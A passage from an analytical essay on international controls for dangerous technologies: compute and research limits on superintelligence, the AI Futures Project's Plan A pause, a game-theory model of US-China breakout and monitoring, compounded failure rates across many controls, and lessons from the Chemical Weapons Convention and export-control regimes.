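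The pace could be much faster or slower than threefold a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's chatbots, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress. But some new methods may help only in large training runs. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a rival plan in July 2026. In the online debate about it, one commenter said that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but gave no evidence. Still, if small runs gained in ten years only what large runs gain in one, the hundredfold fall would take about 42 years instead of 4.2.

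Another participant in the debate thought heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could delay advanced AI by 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if research on algorithms continued. This estimate is also a judgement. People who take the problem seriously therefore disagree about whether a limit on compute alone would last a few years or a few decades.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips, because AI can improve through either. Steady progress would give some warning that the limits were becoming too loose, but a sudden advance like the transformer might give very little. Researchers might also develop a method unlike today's that needs far less compute, and counting chips would then achieve little.

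The treaty would forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, but allow narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work. Governments could interview them, gather intelligence and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest somebody had done forbidden research.

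Governments can probably keep track of tens of thousands of people, but ideas are much harder to find than data centres. The gas centrifuge spread partly through one unclassified report, and a new algorithm could spread faster because it needs no machine shop. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of better algorithms dramatically. Even a cap of eight H100s would have allowed about half of the innovations it catalogued. The treaty therefore needs the research ban, but that is the part inspectors would find hardest to verify.

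Bostrom's point about neighbouring fields applies here too. Better chips, mathematics and software developed for harmless purposes could make forbidden training cheaper. The longer the halt lasts, the more of this work governments would have to restrict, and officials could abuse their power to monitor scientists. Scher and colleagues answer that racing to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because a handful of people might end up controlling the superintelligence.

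### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a shorter pause, which it calls Plan A. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. It expects superintelligence in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments do not act.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises the timetable, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Before the pause, developers keep improving AI under a ceiling that both governments raise together. During the pause, the two countries use expert-level AI to work out how to make more powerful systems safe.

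Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, explains how the two governments would monitor each other. They would control the few factories that make AI chips, locate an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, and move them to licensed data centres open to the other side's auditors. Each government would assume that its rival had hidden the remaining 1.5%. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with that few chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive AI system. The two governments would therefore have to achieve the agreement's purpose before such a project could succeed.

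Astral Codex Ten also expects the agreement to become unworkable once a dangerous AI can be trained on the sort of hardware a university owns, since anyone could hide a few such machines in scattered places. Stopping improvements in chips and algorithms might take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown. The plan is to finish before the control fails, on the assumption that cheaper computing will eventually defeat it.

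Scher and colleagues would ban dangerous research. Plan A would instead require the leading companies to publish their algorithms, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. If one government objected to a line of research, it could raise the matter with the other, and the two might agree to ban it. AI would improve mainly through the use of more monitored chips, while governments deliberately slowed the discovery of better algorithms.

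One critic in the online debate objected that AI has advanced largely because researchers share their discoveries freely, and proposed making it a crime to share advanced methods with anyone without a security clearance. One of the plan's authors replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI systems are. Someone else pointed out that if American and Chinese officials both supervised the secret research, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm and could each run it without the other knowing.

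### How long each agreement would have to last

The AI Futures Project opposes a halt of several decades mainly because it expects the agreement to collapse. It notes that the START nuclear treaties fell apart after thirty years, and it thinks even a well-run full halt "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". A race that resumed during a crisis might be worse than a planned restart.

This argument also counts against Plan A, whose agreement has to last eleven years, from 2029 to 2040. If an agreement has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 31% chance of lasting eleven years and a 4% chance of lasting thirty. At 2% a year, which is close to the average for international organisations, the chances are 80% and 55%. Plan A's shorter term is a large advantage if such agreements are very fragile and a smaller one if they are fairly stable. Plan A acknowledges uncertainty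 and says that people who expect an agreement to be stable have more reason to prefer the full halt.

Plan A also requires the two countries to build many new data centres, which would give both a fast start if the agreement collapsed. To prevent this, China's new data centres would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia. Each country could then seize the other's data centres, which would be nearby, so the owner would destroy its chips first. This would work only if the owner had the time and the will to destroy them. In a supplement to the plan, Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, concludes that building so many data centres makes sense only if this threat and the monitoring are both reliable, and if secret projects are a serious concern.

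### A rival's catch-up time

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long two countries could voluntarily keep such a pause going. His model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. If the follower secretly starts again while the leader waits, it advances through its own research and by picking up methods the leader has already discovered.

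These borrowed methods help most while the gap is wide. As the follower gets closer, there is less left to borrow and it has to rely on its own slower research. If that research runs at a constant speed, the number of months it needs to catch up is

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the remaining gap that borrowing closes each month, and u compares progress from borrowing with progress from the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If borrowing supplies about four-fifths of the follower's progress, u is 3.9, and the follower needs about 12 months to close a six-month lead. The leader therefore has more time than its lead suggests.

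The follower's catch-up time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. A follower that cheats two years into the pause would have four times the research capacity it had at the start, but the same distance to cover. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. The leader still appears to be six months ahead, so the visible lead is a poor guide to how safe the leader is.

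### The price of deterrence

The leader has to discover a breakout, a secret advance beyond the agreed limits, while it can still respond. Gan calls the time available the response window. If monitors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, the chance that they discover it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This is the earlier formula for a constant failure rate, applied to the cheater's secrecy instead of the control.

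Gan scores the possible outcomes for each country. A pause that both keep is worth 2.5 and an open race is worth 1.0. A country that breaks out without an answer gets 3.2, and one that is discovered in time falls back to the race. Keeping the agreement is then at least as good as cheating if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

which simplifies to m ≥ 0.383 / w. Halving the window doubles the monitoring that deterrence requires.

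Countries will also accept monitoring only if it takes away less than they gain by cooperating. In the example, monitoring at level m lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country would accept an m above about 0.056. Deterrence at that level needs a window of at least 6.9 months. After 18.9 months, the follower's catch-up time falls to that length, and from then on the two countries would not voluntarily accept enough monitoring for deterrence.

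| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed per month | Cost to each country | Worth paying (at most 1.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | No |

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains worthwhile until month 31.8. The model stops applying then because a country that cheated would no longer have time to catch up before the example's pause ends at month 36. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries would never agree to cooperate.

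Deterring a breakout is also much easier than preventing one. At the minimum level of monitoring, a follower that cheated would succeed about 68% of the time. The threat of a race makes cheating a poor gamble by Gan's scores, but a reckless or misinformed government might still try it. To cut the chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause, monitors would need to be six times as likely to discover cheating in any month. That much monitoring would lower each country's score by about 5.2, more than three times what cooperation is worth to it. A government that feared a single breakout could be fatal would want monitoring closer to this level.

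### What drives the dates

Gan does not present 18.9 months as a forecast. He says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control, and he chose the monitoring cost for illustration. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month when cooperation is worthwhile |
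|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart after a discovery | 10.9 |
| The follower has equal compute and relies only on its own research | Never |
| The leader would win 55% of control in an open race, not half | 10.8 |
| The leader's own breakout also gets faster as compute grows | 12.4 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
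| AI takes 36 months, not 18, to reach top-expert level at full speed | 19.1 |

Of the inputs Gan varies one at a time, the growth of compute and the cost of monitoring change the date most. How closely the rivals are matched can determine whether they reach an agreement. The speed of AI progress has little effect, partly because Gan adjusts the follower in each case so that it still needs 12 months to catch up at the start.

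His results also depend on how dangerous a race would be. He calculates his scores assuming that a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. His other figures come from a scenario in which a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk. A leader facing that danger would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to respond would not deter anyone. Safety research gradually makes the threat more believable, and cooperation would be worthwhile only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

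Gan also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. But in his simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months would be overtaken and still reach the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. His deadline matters if the follower could turn even a temporary lead into lasting power, for instance through a military or cyber attack, but being overtaken would not be decisive if all that counts is who reaches the most advanced level first.

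The model includes the resources that monitoring uses but not the risk that inspectors might learn secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Including that risk would bring the date forward. But the model also leaves out repeated renewals of the agreement, which could make cooperation easier because each country would have a continuing relationship to lose.

The dates are therefore weak evidence about any real agreement, but the shrinking window is a more robust result, because it follows whenever both sides pause while their capacity to advance keeps growing. The failure rate of such a pause would tend to rise, but a control can last indefinitely only if its failure rate falls. Plan A's five-year pause would last more than three times as long as cooperation does in Gan's main example, so it would need monitoring to become cheaper or the gains from cooperation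 to grow.

Limiting the number of chips would address the cause more directly, because the follower's catch-up time in Gan's model would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing. But Plan A calls for more data centres, and Scher and colleagues would monitor new chips without stopping production. They acknowledge that dismantling existing chips and the factories behind them would give others far more time to step in, since a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

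### Chips and uranium

Governments have controlled nuclear weapons partly by monitoring enriched uranium, and inspectors could track AI chips for some of the same reasons. According to Astral Codex Ten, only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or places close to one of those countries. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so they are hard to hide.

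Making advanced chips is probably harder than enriching uranium, because no team as small as the ones Kemp describes could make them from scratch. A hidden stock of chips would also wear out and fall behind newer chips, whereas enriched uranium stays usable for as long as anyone might want to hide it. Chips may therefore be easier to control than enriched uranium, judging only by how hard each is to obtain.

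However, physics sets how much uranium a bomb needs, and no software can reduce the 25 kilograms that inspectors watch for. Algorithmic progress does reduce the computing needed to build an AI system of a given capability. If that requirement fell by two-thirds each year, a hidden store of chips one hundredth the size needed for a dangerous system would be large enough in just over four years, without its owner adding any chips.

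Chips are also harder to inspect than uranium. Inspectors mostly need to know how much uranium there is, where it is and how enriched it is, but for chips they also need to know what is being computed, because the same data centre can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next. A thief could also copy a finished model, since it is a computer file. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to stop development before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

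The comparison with uranium is strongest while training a dangerous system takes thousands of chips, and it weakens as that number falls. Once a university laboratory or a small company could train such a system, controls would have to reach private groups as well as governments, and the nuclear record offers little guidance on how to do that.

### What the United States and China have agreed

As of 10 November 2026, the United States and China had announced plans to talk about AI but no joint limit on it. After a summit in September, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

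The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The name therefore makes the talks sound closer to a pause than they are. The Chinese government's statement uses almost the same wording but says "AI".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that a meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the US-China dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they would also keep competing. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

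None of these steps is a control, because none bans, delays or restricts anything. A channel for reporting incidents could still help a later agreement, since governments would have to tell an accident from a breakout quickly. But both proposed agreements depend on a limit on training runs, a count of each side's chips and inspections, and the announced plans include none of these.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

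The most useful missing figure is how fast the compute that small training runs need to reach a fixed capability is falling. To measure this, a laboratory could use the newest public methods each year to match the same 2025 test results, and record the least compute that succeeds. If that amount falls threefold a year, a limit on compute will not last long without a ban on research. If it falls by only a tenth a year, the limit could last for decades, and the research ban would be much less urgent.

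Governments could also test whether inspectors can find hidden chips. Without a treaty, one agency could hide a known number of small data centres while another searched for them. These trials would show whether 98.5% is realistic, what monitoring costs and how long the search takes. In Gan's example, monitoring that takes 31 months on average to discover a breakout can deter one at the start of the pause, but by month 24 the average must fall to 15 months.

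Catch-up times are easier to observe. Researchers could record how long a second developer takes to match each leading model, and how much it relies on published or leaked methods. If most followers depend on those methods, a country that stops first has more time than its lead suggests. If followers could keep pace on their own, that country would have less time from the start, and a pause would need either much cheaper monitoring or a limit on the number of chips.

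## The arithmetic of controlling many technologies at once

Even if a pause on AI held for decades, governments would still have to control nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and later inventions. Each extra control is one more that can fail. This section uses illustrative failure rates, arrival times and building times to show how the burden grows.

Suppose that governments maintain n controls, each with the same chance h of failing in any year, and that the controls fail independently. The yearly rates add up to nh, so the formula for one control becomes

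chance that none fails in T years = e^(−nhT)

If each control has a failure rate of 0.5% a year, a single control has a 78% chance of lasting 50 years, but the chance that ten all last that long is only 8%. To raise that chance to 78%, governments would have to cut each control's failure rate to 0.05% a year, a tenth of the original rate.

| Number of controls | Chance that none fails in 50 years, at 0.5% a year each (illustration) | The same, at 0.05% a year each (illustration) |
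|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 98% |
| 3 | 47% | 93% |
| 10 | 8% | 78% |
| 30 | 0.06% | 47% |

Real controls would differ in quality, and the weakest can account for most of the risk. Suppose nine of ten controls each have a failure rate of 0.05% a year and the tenth has a rate of 2%. The chance that none fails in 50 years is 29%. Making the nine good controls perfect would raise it to 37%, but halving the failure rate of the bad one would raise it to 48%.

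### When the list keeps growing

Governments would face the ten technologies over time rather than all on the first day. Suppose they start with no controls, add the first after two and a half years, and add another every five years after that. After 50 years they have ten controls with an average age of 25 years, which makes a total of 250 years in which a control could have failed. If each control has a 0.5% chance of failing each year, the chance that none has failed is about 29%.

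That is better than 8%, but the advantage does not last. After a century there are twenty controls and 1,000 control-years, and the chance that none has failed is below 1%, compared with 61% for a single control. When the list grows steadily, doubling the period quadruples the number of control-years, rather than doubling it as it would for one control.

This matters even if individual controls can last forever. If ten independent controls have failure rates that halve every 30 years, as in the earlier example, each has a 65% chance of never failing, but the chance that none of them ever fails is only 1.3%. In an endless series of such controls, at least one is certain to fail. One can therefore believe that any particular control might be permanent and still expect an attempt to control many technologies to fail for at least one of them.

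There are two ways to avoid an eventual failure. People might run out of dangerous things to invent, or governments might improve fast enough at building controls. If each new control carried half the lifetime risk of the one before it, there would be a 42% chance that none in an endless series ever failed.

### Technologies waiting for a control

Governments also need time to agree on a control and set it up. If a dangerous technology appears every 5 years and each control takes 15 years to set up, three technologies are uncontrolled on average. This backlog equals the number of technologies that appear each year multiplied by the years each one waits for a control. If technologies appeared ten times as often and controls still took 15 years, thirty would be uncontrolled on average.

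To keep the backlog at three, governments would have to build each control in 18 months. Starting early would help, but faster invention also shortens the warning. With ten years of warning, a technology goes uncontrolled for only five years, and the backlog at the ordinary pace is one. If invention then speeds up tenfold, the warning shrinks to one year and the backlog grows to 28.

### A century of invention in ten years

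MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI will more likely than not speed up technological progress roughly tenfold. They illustrate this by compressing the inventions of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. In that scenario, the first atomic test takes place early in 1927, about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Non-Proliferation Treaty actually took effect some 25 years after the first test. If diplomats in the scenario had taken as long, the treaty would have arrived in 1952, seventeen years after the decade ended.

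MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI's research effort by how many human researchers it would take to do the same thinking. They estimate that this effort is growing about 25-fold a year, because each year developers can run roughly ten times as many copies of an equally capable system on the same chips and have about 2.5 times as many chips. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. The comparison slightly favors AI because it counts all of AI's efficiency gains but leaves out the better tools that human researchers get. Correcting for this would hardly change so large a gap.

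They think AI's research effort will probably match that of all human researchers within two decades. To make a century of progress in the decade after that, total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold during the decade. A tenfold increase would not be enough, because easy discoveries come first and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work.

In the paper's conservative scenario, the largest training runs have stopped growing and AI does not start a self-sustaining cycle of improvements to its own software. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. The paper raises the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which still leaves a thousandfold margin.

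This allowance is the most doubtful step, because it assumes that enough thinking can make up for slow experiments. If a project takes ten years, five of thinking and five of waiting for experiments, an AI that thought infinitely fast would only halve the time.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds this kind of bottleneck into a model of the American economy. Every task in the model is essential, so the slowest ones limit output however fast machines perform the rest. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. These figures are preliminary and describe income rather than inventions.

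MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average across fields. Medicine and particle physics could stall while mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced quickly, and researchers could use simulations or design much better experiments. That is a fair defence of their claim about overall progress, but for controls it matters more which fields speed up. Software for cyberattacks or for steering swarms of drones might arrive earlier than weapons that need years of laboratory work.

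Slow economic growth would not guarantee safety either. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that bottlenecks delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward, since an attacker needs to break only one essential link. Someone could use an AI that excels only at software to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Sceptics also doubt that AI's own growth would continue. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's case against explosive AI progress cites evidence that exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains. This would limit growth less if developers used their extra computing power to run more copies of their AIs instead of smarter AIs.

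*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself without more chips or staff. On the paper's calibration, this would require each one-point gain on a standard index of AI capability to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The paper roughly estimates the increase at 9% since coding agents arrived, though the figure has been rising. MacAskill and Moorhouse gave such a software loop only about an even chance, and their conservative scenario does not depend on it. The result therefore counts against the fastest forecasts more than against theirs.

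### After a burst of invention

Suppose three technologies are waiting to be controlled when a fast decade begins, twenty more appear during it, and the pace then returns to normal. About 21 would be uncontrolled at the end of the decade, so the backlog would not have had time to reach thirty.

The backlog then depends on how many controls governments can build at once. If there is no limit, it falls back to three after 15 years. If governments have only enough diplomats and experts to work on three at a time, they finish one control every five years. New technologies appear at the same rate, so the backlog stays at 21.

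AI might make governments faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention AI systems that broker agreements and ways of checking compliance without exposing secrets. But they warn that new treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and that even superintelligence might not shorten the process dramatically. Terms of political office also stay the same length when research speeds up.

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026) warns that years of AI progress could happen in months. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The paper recommends developing verification tools before any agreement needs them, and possibly limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. The tools would shorten the wait for a control, and the limit would slow the rate at which new technologies join the backlog.

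A control on AI also affects how hard it is to control other technologies. If the control failed and AI then sped up research in general, governments would have to control more technologies, with less time for each.

### Failures with a common cause

The 8% figure depends on controls failing independently, which is unlikely. Most controls would rely on the same few powerful states, so a war between those states could end several at once. International organisations have also tended to collapse together.

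Suppose again that ten controls each have a failure rate of 0.5% a year, but that some of this risk comes from a single event that would end them all.

| Share of each control's risk that is common to all ten (illustration) | Chance that none fails in 50 years | Chance that one event ends all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 0% |
| Half | 25% | 12% |
| Four-fifths | 50% | 18% |
| All | 78% | 22% |

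A common cause of failure makes 50 years with no failures much more likely. Each control still has a 22% chance of failing in that time, so the average number that fail is 2.2 in every row, but a common cause makes the failures happen together. If the controls are independent, the chance that all ten fail at some point in those 50 years is less than one in three million.

Scattered failures are probably easier to survive than a joint collapse, because governments can repair one control while the others hold. After a joint collapse, they would have to rebuild everything at once, perhaps during a war. If most of the risk were shared, a long period without failures would also be misleading evidence, because it would mainly show that the war had not happened yet.

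### Failures the world can survive

Controls can fail without causing a catastrophe, as the spread of nuclear weapons has shown, so general control does not need a perfect record. If ten controls each have a 0.5% chance of failing per year, and one failure in ten is catastrophic, the chance of avoiding every failure for 50 years is 8%, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 78%. That is the same as the chance of a single control lasting 50 years without any failure. This assumes that governments repair each control after a lesser failure.

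The result depends heavily on the assumption that one failure in ten is catastrophic. If half of all failures were catastrophic, the 78% would fall to 29%. The share surely differs between technologies, and would be much higher for a virus that anyone could release than for a bomb that one more government keeps in storage. Governments could therefore do more good by concentrating on the few controls whose failure would be catastrophic than by trying to make all ten equally reliable.

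### Counting controls instead of technologies

Ten technologies may need fewer than ten controls, because one control can cover several. For example, one rule for companies that make DNA to order could cover many pathogens. If three controls covered all ten technologies, the chance that none failed in 50 years would be 47% at the same illustrative rate. The number n is also partly arbitrary, since an official could describe one treaty as two without making it more likely to fail. Adding a technology raises the risk only if it adds new ways for a control to fail.

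Sharing staff and expertise can lower the cost of each control, but it can also spread people too thinly. Suppose one team of inspectors takes on three controls instead of one, and the failure rate of each triples to 1.5% a year. The chance that none fails in 50 years drops from 47% to 11%. Corruption or incompetence in a shared agency could also make all the controls fail together.

Some inventions would make older controls unnecessary. If a dangerous technology appears every 5 years and a good defence against it follows 50 years later on average, the number that need controlling levels off at ten instead of growing forever. If dangerous technologies arrive ten times as fast but defences still take 50 years, the number levels off at a hundred. If the wait for defences also falls to 5 years, it stays at ten. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors and stockpiles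 of protective equipment as defences. AI could speed up the design of both, but somebody would still have to manufacture the equipment and install the lights.

### What researchers would have to measure

Researchers could estimate how often dangerous technologies appear by fixing a definition in advance and counting the technologies from the past century that meet it. For each one, they could record how long it took to get a working control and then an adequate defence. To judge how much risk is shared, they would need to know when and why controls failed, so they could separate failures with a common cause from coincidences.

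The share of failures that would be catastrophic is harder to measure, and history is a poor guide to it. Even if none of thirty past failures had been a catastrophe, the true share could still be almost 10%. Experts would have to judge each technology separately by how many people it could kill before anyone responded.

It is easier to find out whether AI is about to speed up invention, because companies already hold much of the evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Those figures would show whether AI research is accelerating. To learn whether work on dangerous technologies is accelerating too, researchers would need similar figures from fields such as biology, where the time experiments take may still limit progress.

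## How existing controls cope with many technologies

Governments could leave fewer technologies uncontrolled if existing rules covered new inventions without a new treaty for each one. Several systems already try to do this. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies to any poison used as a weapon, four groups of exporting countries control goods from lasers to DNA machines, and a single UN resolution covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

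### Lists and purposes

A rule can list the items it covers or forbid a purpose. Companies and customs officers can check a list to see whether it covers a product, but its writers can include only what they know about, and they have to keep revising it. A ban by purpose covers anything made or kept for a forbidden use, including inventions nobody foresaw. It is harder to enforce because inspectors have to judge intentions, and a factory can use the same tank to grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon.

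The Chemical Weapons Convention combines the two methods. Its basic ban covers every toxic chemical, except in types and amounts that suit a permitted purpose such as industry, medicine or protection against gas. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Chlorine is on none of the convention's lists because industry uses so much of it, but using it as a weapon is still a violation.

Inspectors use the lists, called schedules, to decide where to look. Schedule 1 contains the most toxic known chemical weapons and the ingredients for the last stage of making them. States must declare the facilities that handle these chemicals and open those facilities to inspectors. No state may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total.

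The Biological Weapons Convention does not list the microbes and toxins it bans. Its members promise never to make or keep any, whatever their origin, in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Diplomats agreed this wording in 1972, before anyone had engineered a bacterium, but it still covers engineered bacteria. However, it gives inspectors little to measure. Even the quantity of a microbe is weak evidence, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample.

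### How Novichok joined the list

The chemical schedules stayed the same from 1997, when the convention took effect, until June 2020. For much of that time, people outside Russia suspected that Soviet scientists had developed Novichok agents, a family of nerve agents more toxic than those on Schedule 1. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) explains that the agents were not listed because their chemical structures were uncertain. Scientific advisers to the OPCW, which runs the convention, considered them in 2011, but the published structures contradicted one another and the advisers found no data that could confirm them. Secrecy therefore kept the agents off the schedules as well as hidden from inspectors.

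That changed after the Salisbury poisoning of March 2018, when OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition to Schedule 1 in October, and Russia made a rival proposal in November. The OPCW's Executive Council accepted the three countries' proposal and rejected Russia's, largely because one of its five parts did not qualify.

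Any member then had 90 days to object. Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, so both went to a conference of all members. Russia revised its proposal, and the conference adopted the two together on 27 November 2019. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia dropped its objection after the others accepted its alternative.

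The change took effect about 20 months after the first proposal and 27 months after the attack. That is fast for an arms control treaty, but it took a public attack and a later death from the same agent to start the process.

In August 2020, two months after the new list took effect, Alexei Navalny was poisoned. Kelle reports that OPCW samples contained a nerve agent that was not on any of the schedules, although its structure combined features of several newly added chemicals. Its use was still illegal under the general-purpose criterion. Kelle sees the case as a sign of the limits of lists and wants members to reaffirm the general ban.

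The case also shows that better definitions can achieve little on their own. Listing a chemical obliges states to declare work on it, which helps with honest governments and with factories that are hard to hide. A state with a secret laboratory would leave it out of its declaration.

### Four groups that work by consensus

Export controls cover more kinds of technology than either convention. They require companies to get a licence before selling certain goods abroad, including "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, four informal groups of countries agree on which goods should need a licence.

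| Group | Founded | What its lists cover | Is Russia a member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear materials, equipment and technology | Yes |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Goods useful for chemical and biological weapons | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to carry weapons of mass destruction | Yes |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | Yes |

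These groups have little bureaucracy of their own. Australia acts as the Australia Group's informal secretariat, while Japan is the contact point for the nuclear group and France for the missile group. National licensing offices do most of the work. Many countries outside the groups also follow the lists, so one agreed entry can change the law in dozens of countries.

In all four groups, every member has to agree before an item joins a list. This rule is practical because a country is unlikely to enforce a control it opposed, but it also lets one member block all the others. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* reports that adding a technology to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years. It attributes such delays to the need for all 42 members to agree, the single plenary meeting each year and the difficulty of removing Russia. Because of the pandemic, the arrangement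 held no plenary between 2019 and the end of 2022.

Russia has been blocking new entries to the control list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Are new US export controls rules on chips and other critical tech* says members could not agree on any significant addition in 2023 or 2024, so the list still lacked quantum computers and equipment for 3D-printing metal. Members cannot expel Russia because the arrangement has no procedure for it, and Russia could veto creating one.

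Russia has an obvious reason to object. EU sanctions forbid selling Russia anything on the EU's dual-use list, and that list largely copies the four groups' decisions. By voting for a new entry, Russia would be helping to cut off its own supplies from the EU.

Members can still agree on less contentious changes. At their December 2025 meeting, they revised entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, and removed controls on some underwater lights and temperature sensors that no longer mattered to armed forces, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

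The Australia Group is a useful comparison because it has about as many members and the same consensus rule, but Russia is not a member. It recently tightened its control on machines that build DNA, lowering the threshold from unbroken chains of more than 1,500 bases, the chemical letters of DNA, to chains of 500. This suggests that disagreement among particular members does more damage than the consensus rule or the number of members. But this is only one comparison, and the Australia Group also deals with a narrower subject on which its members have fewer commercial disputes.

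### Going around a veto

In 2024, France, Britain, Canada, Italy and several other countries put their own controls on quantum computers, advanced chips or both. The United States did so too in September, and let companies export the listed goods without a separate licence to countries with equivalent controls. CSIS counted 11 such countries and 24 technologies, although not every country qualified for every technology.

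The EU took longer to act as a bloc, because its rules said that changes to the common list had to follow commitments its members had accepted internationally. In January 2024 the European Commission proposed getting around the Wassenaar deadlock by treating a commitment accepted by all EU members as sufficient to add an item to the list. The members accepted a first set of commitments in May 2025 and a second in April 2026.

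According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the European Commission writes each new list, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, normally have two months to object. If neither objects, the list becomes law.

| List | Period measured | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons schedules | First Novichok proposal to legal effect, 2018–2020 | About 20 months |
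| Wassenaar list | Adding a new technology, by CSIS's account | Up to 3 years |
| EU-only entries, first set | Members' commitments to publication, 2025 | About 6 months |
| EU-only entries, second set | Members' notice to the Commission to publication, 2026 | About 7 months |

The EU times don't include the earlier talks, some of which took place in the Wassenaar Arrangement itself. SIPRI argues that Wassenaar's discussions of quantum computers, chips and 3D printing helped to produce the later national and EU controls. So a deadlocked group can still be useful as a place where engineers from different governments work out what a sensible control-list entry would look like.

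The new entries on chips show how complicated such lists become. The 2025 list covered chips with a processing score of at least 6,000. The list that took effect on 20 November 2026 also covers chips designed for data centres that score between 1,600 and 6,000, if their density (the score divided by the area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. A data-centre chip with a score of 4,000 and an area of 600 square millimetres has a density of 6.7 and needs a licence. With an area of 800 square millimetres, its density would be 5.0 and it would not need one. Any such threshold gives manufacturers a reason to design products that fall just outside it. The condition that a chip be designed for data centres also adds a test of purpose to the list.

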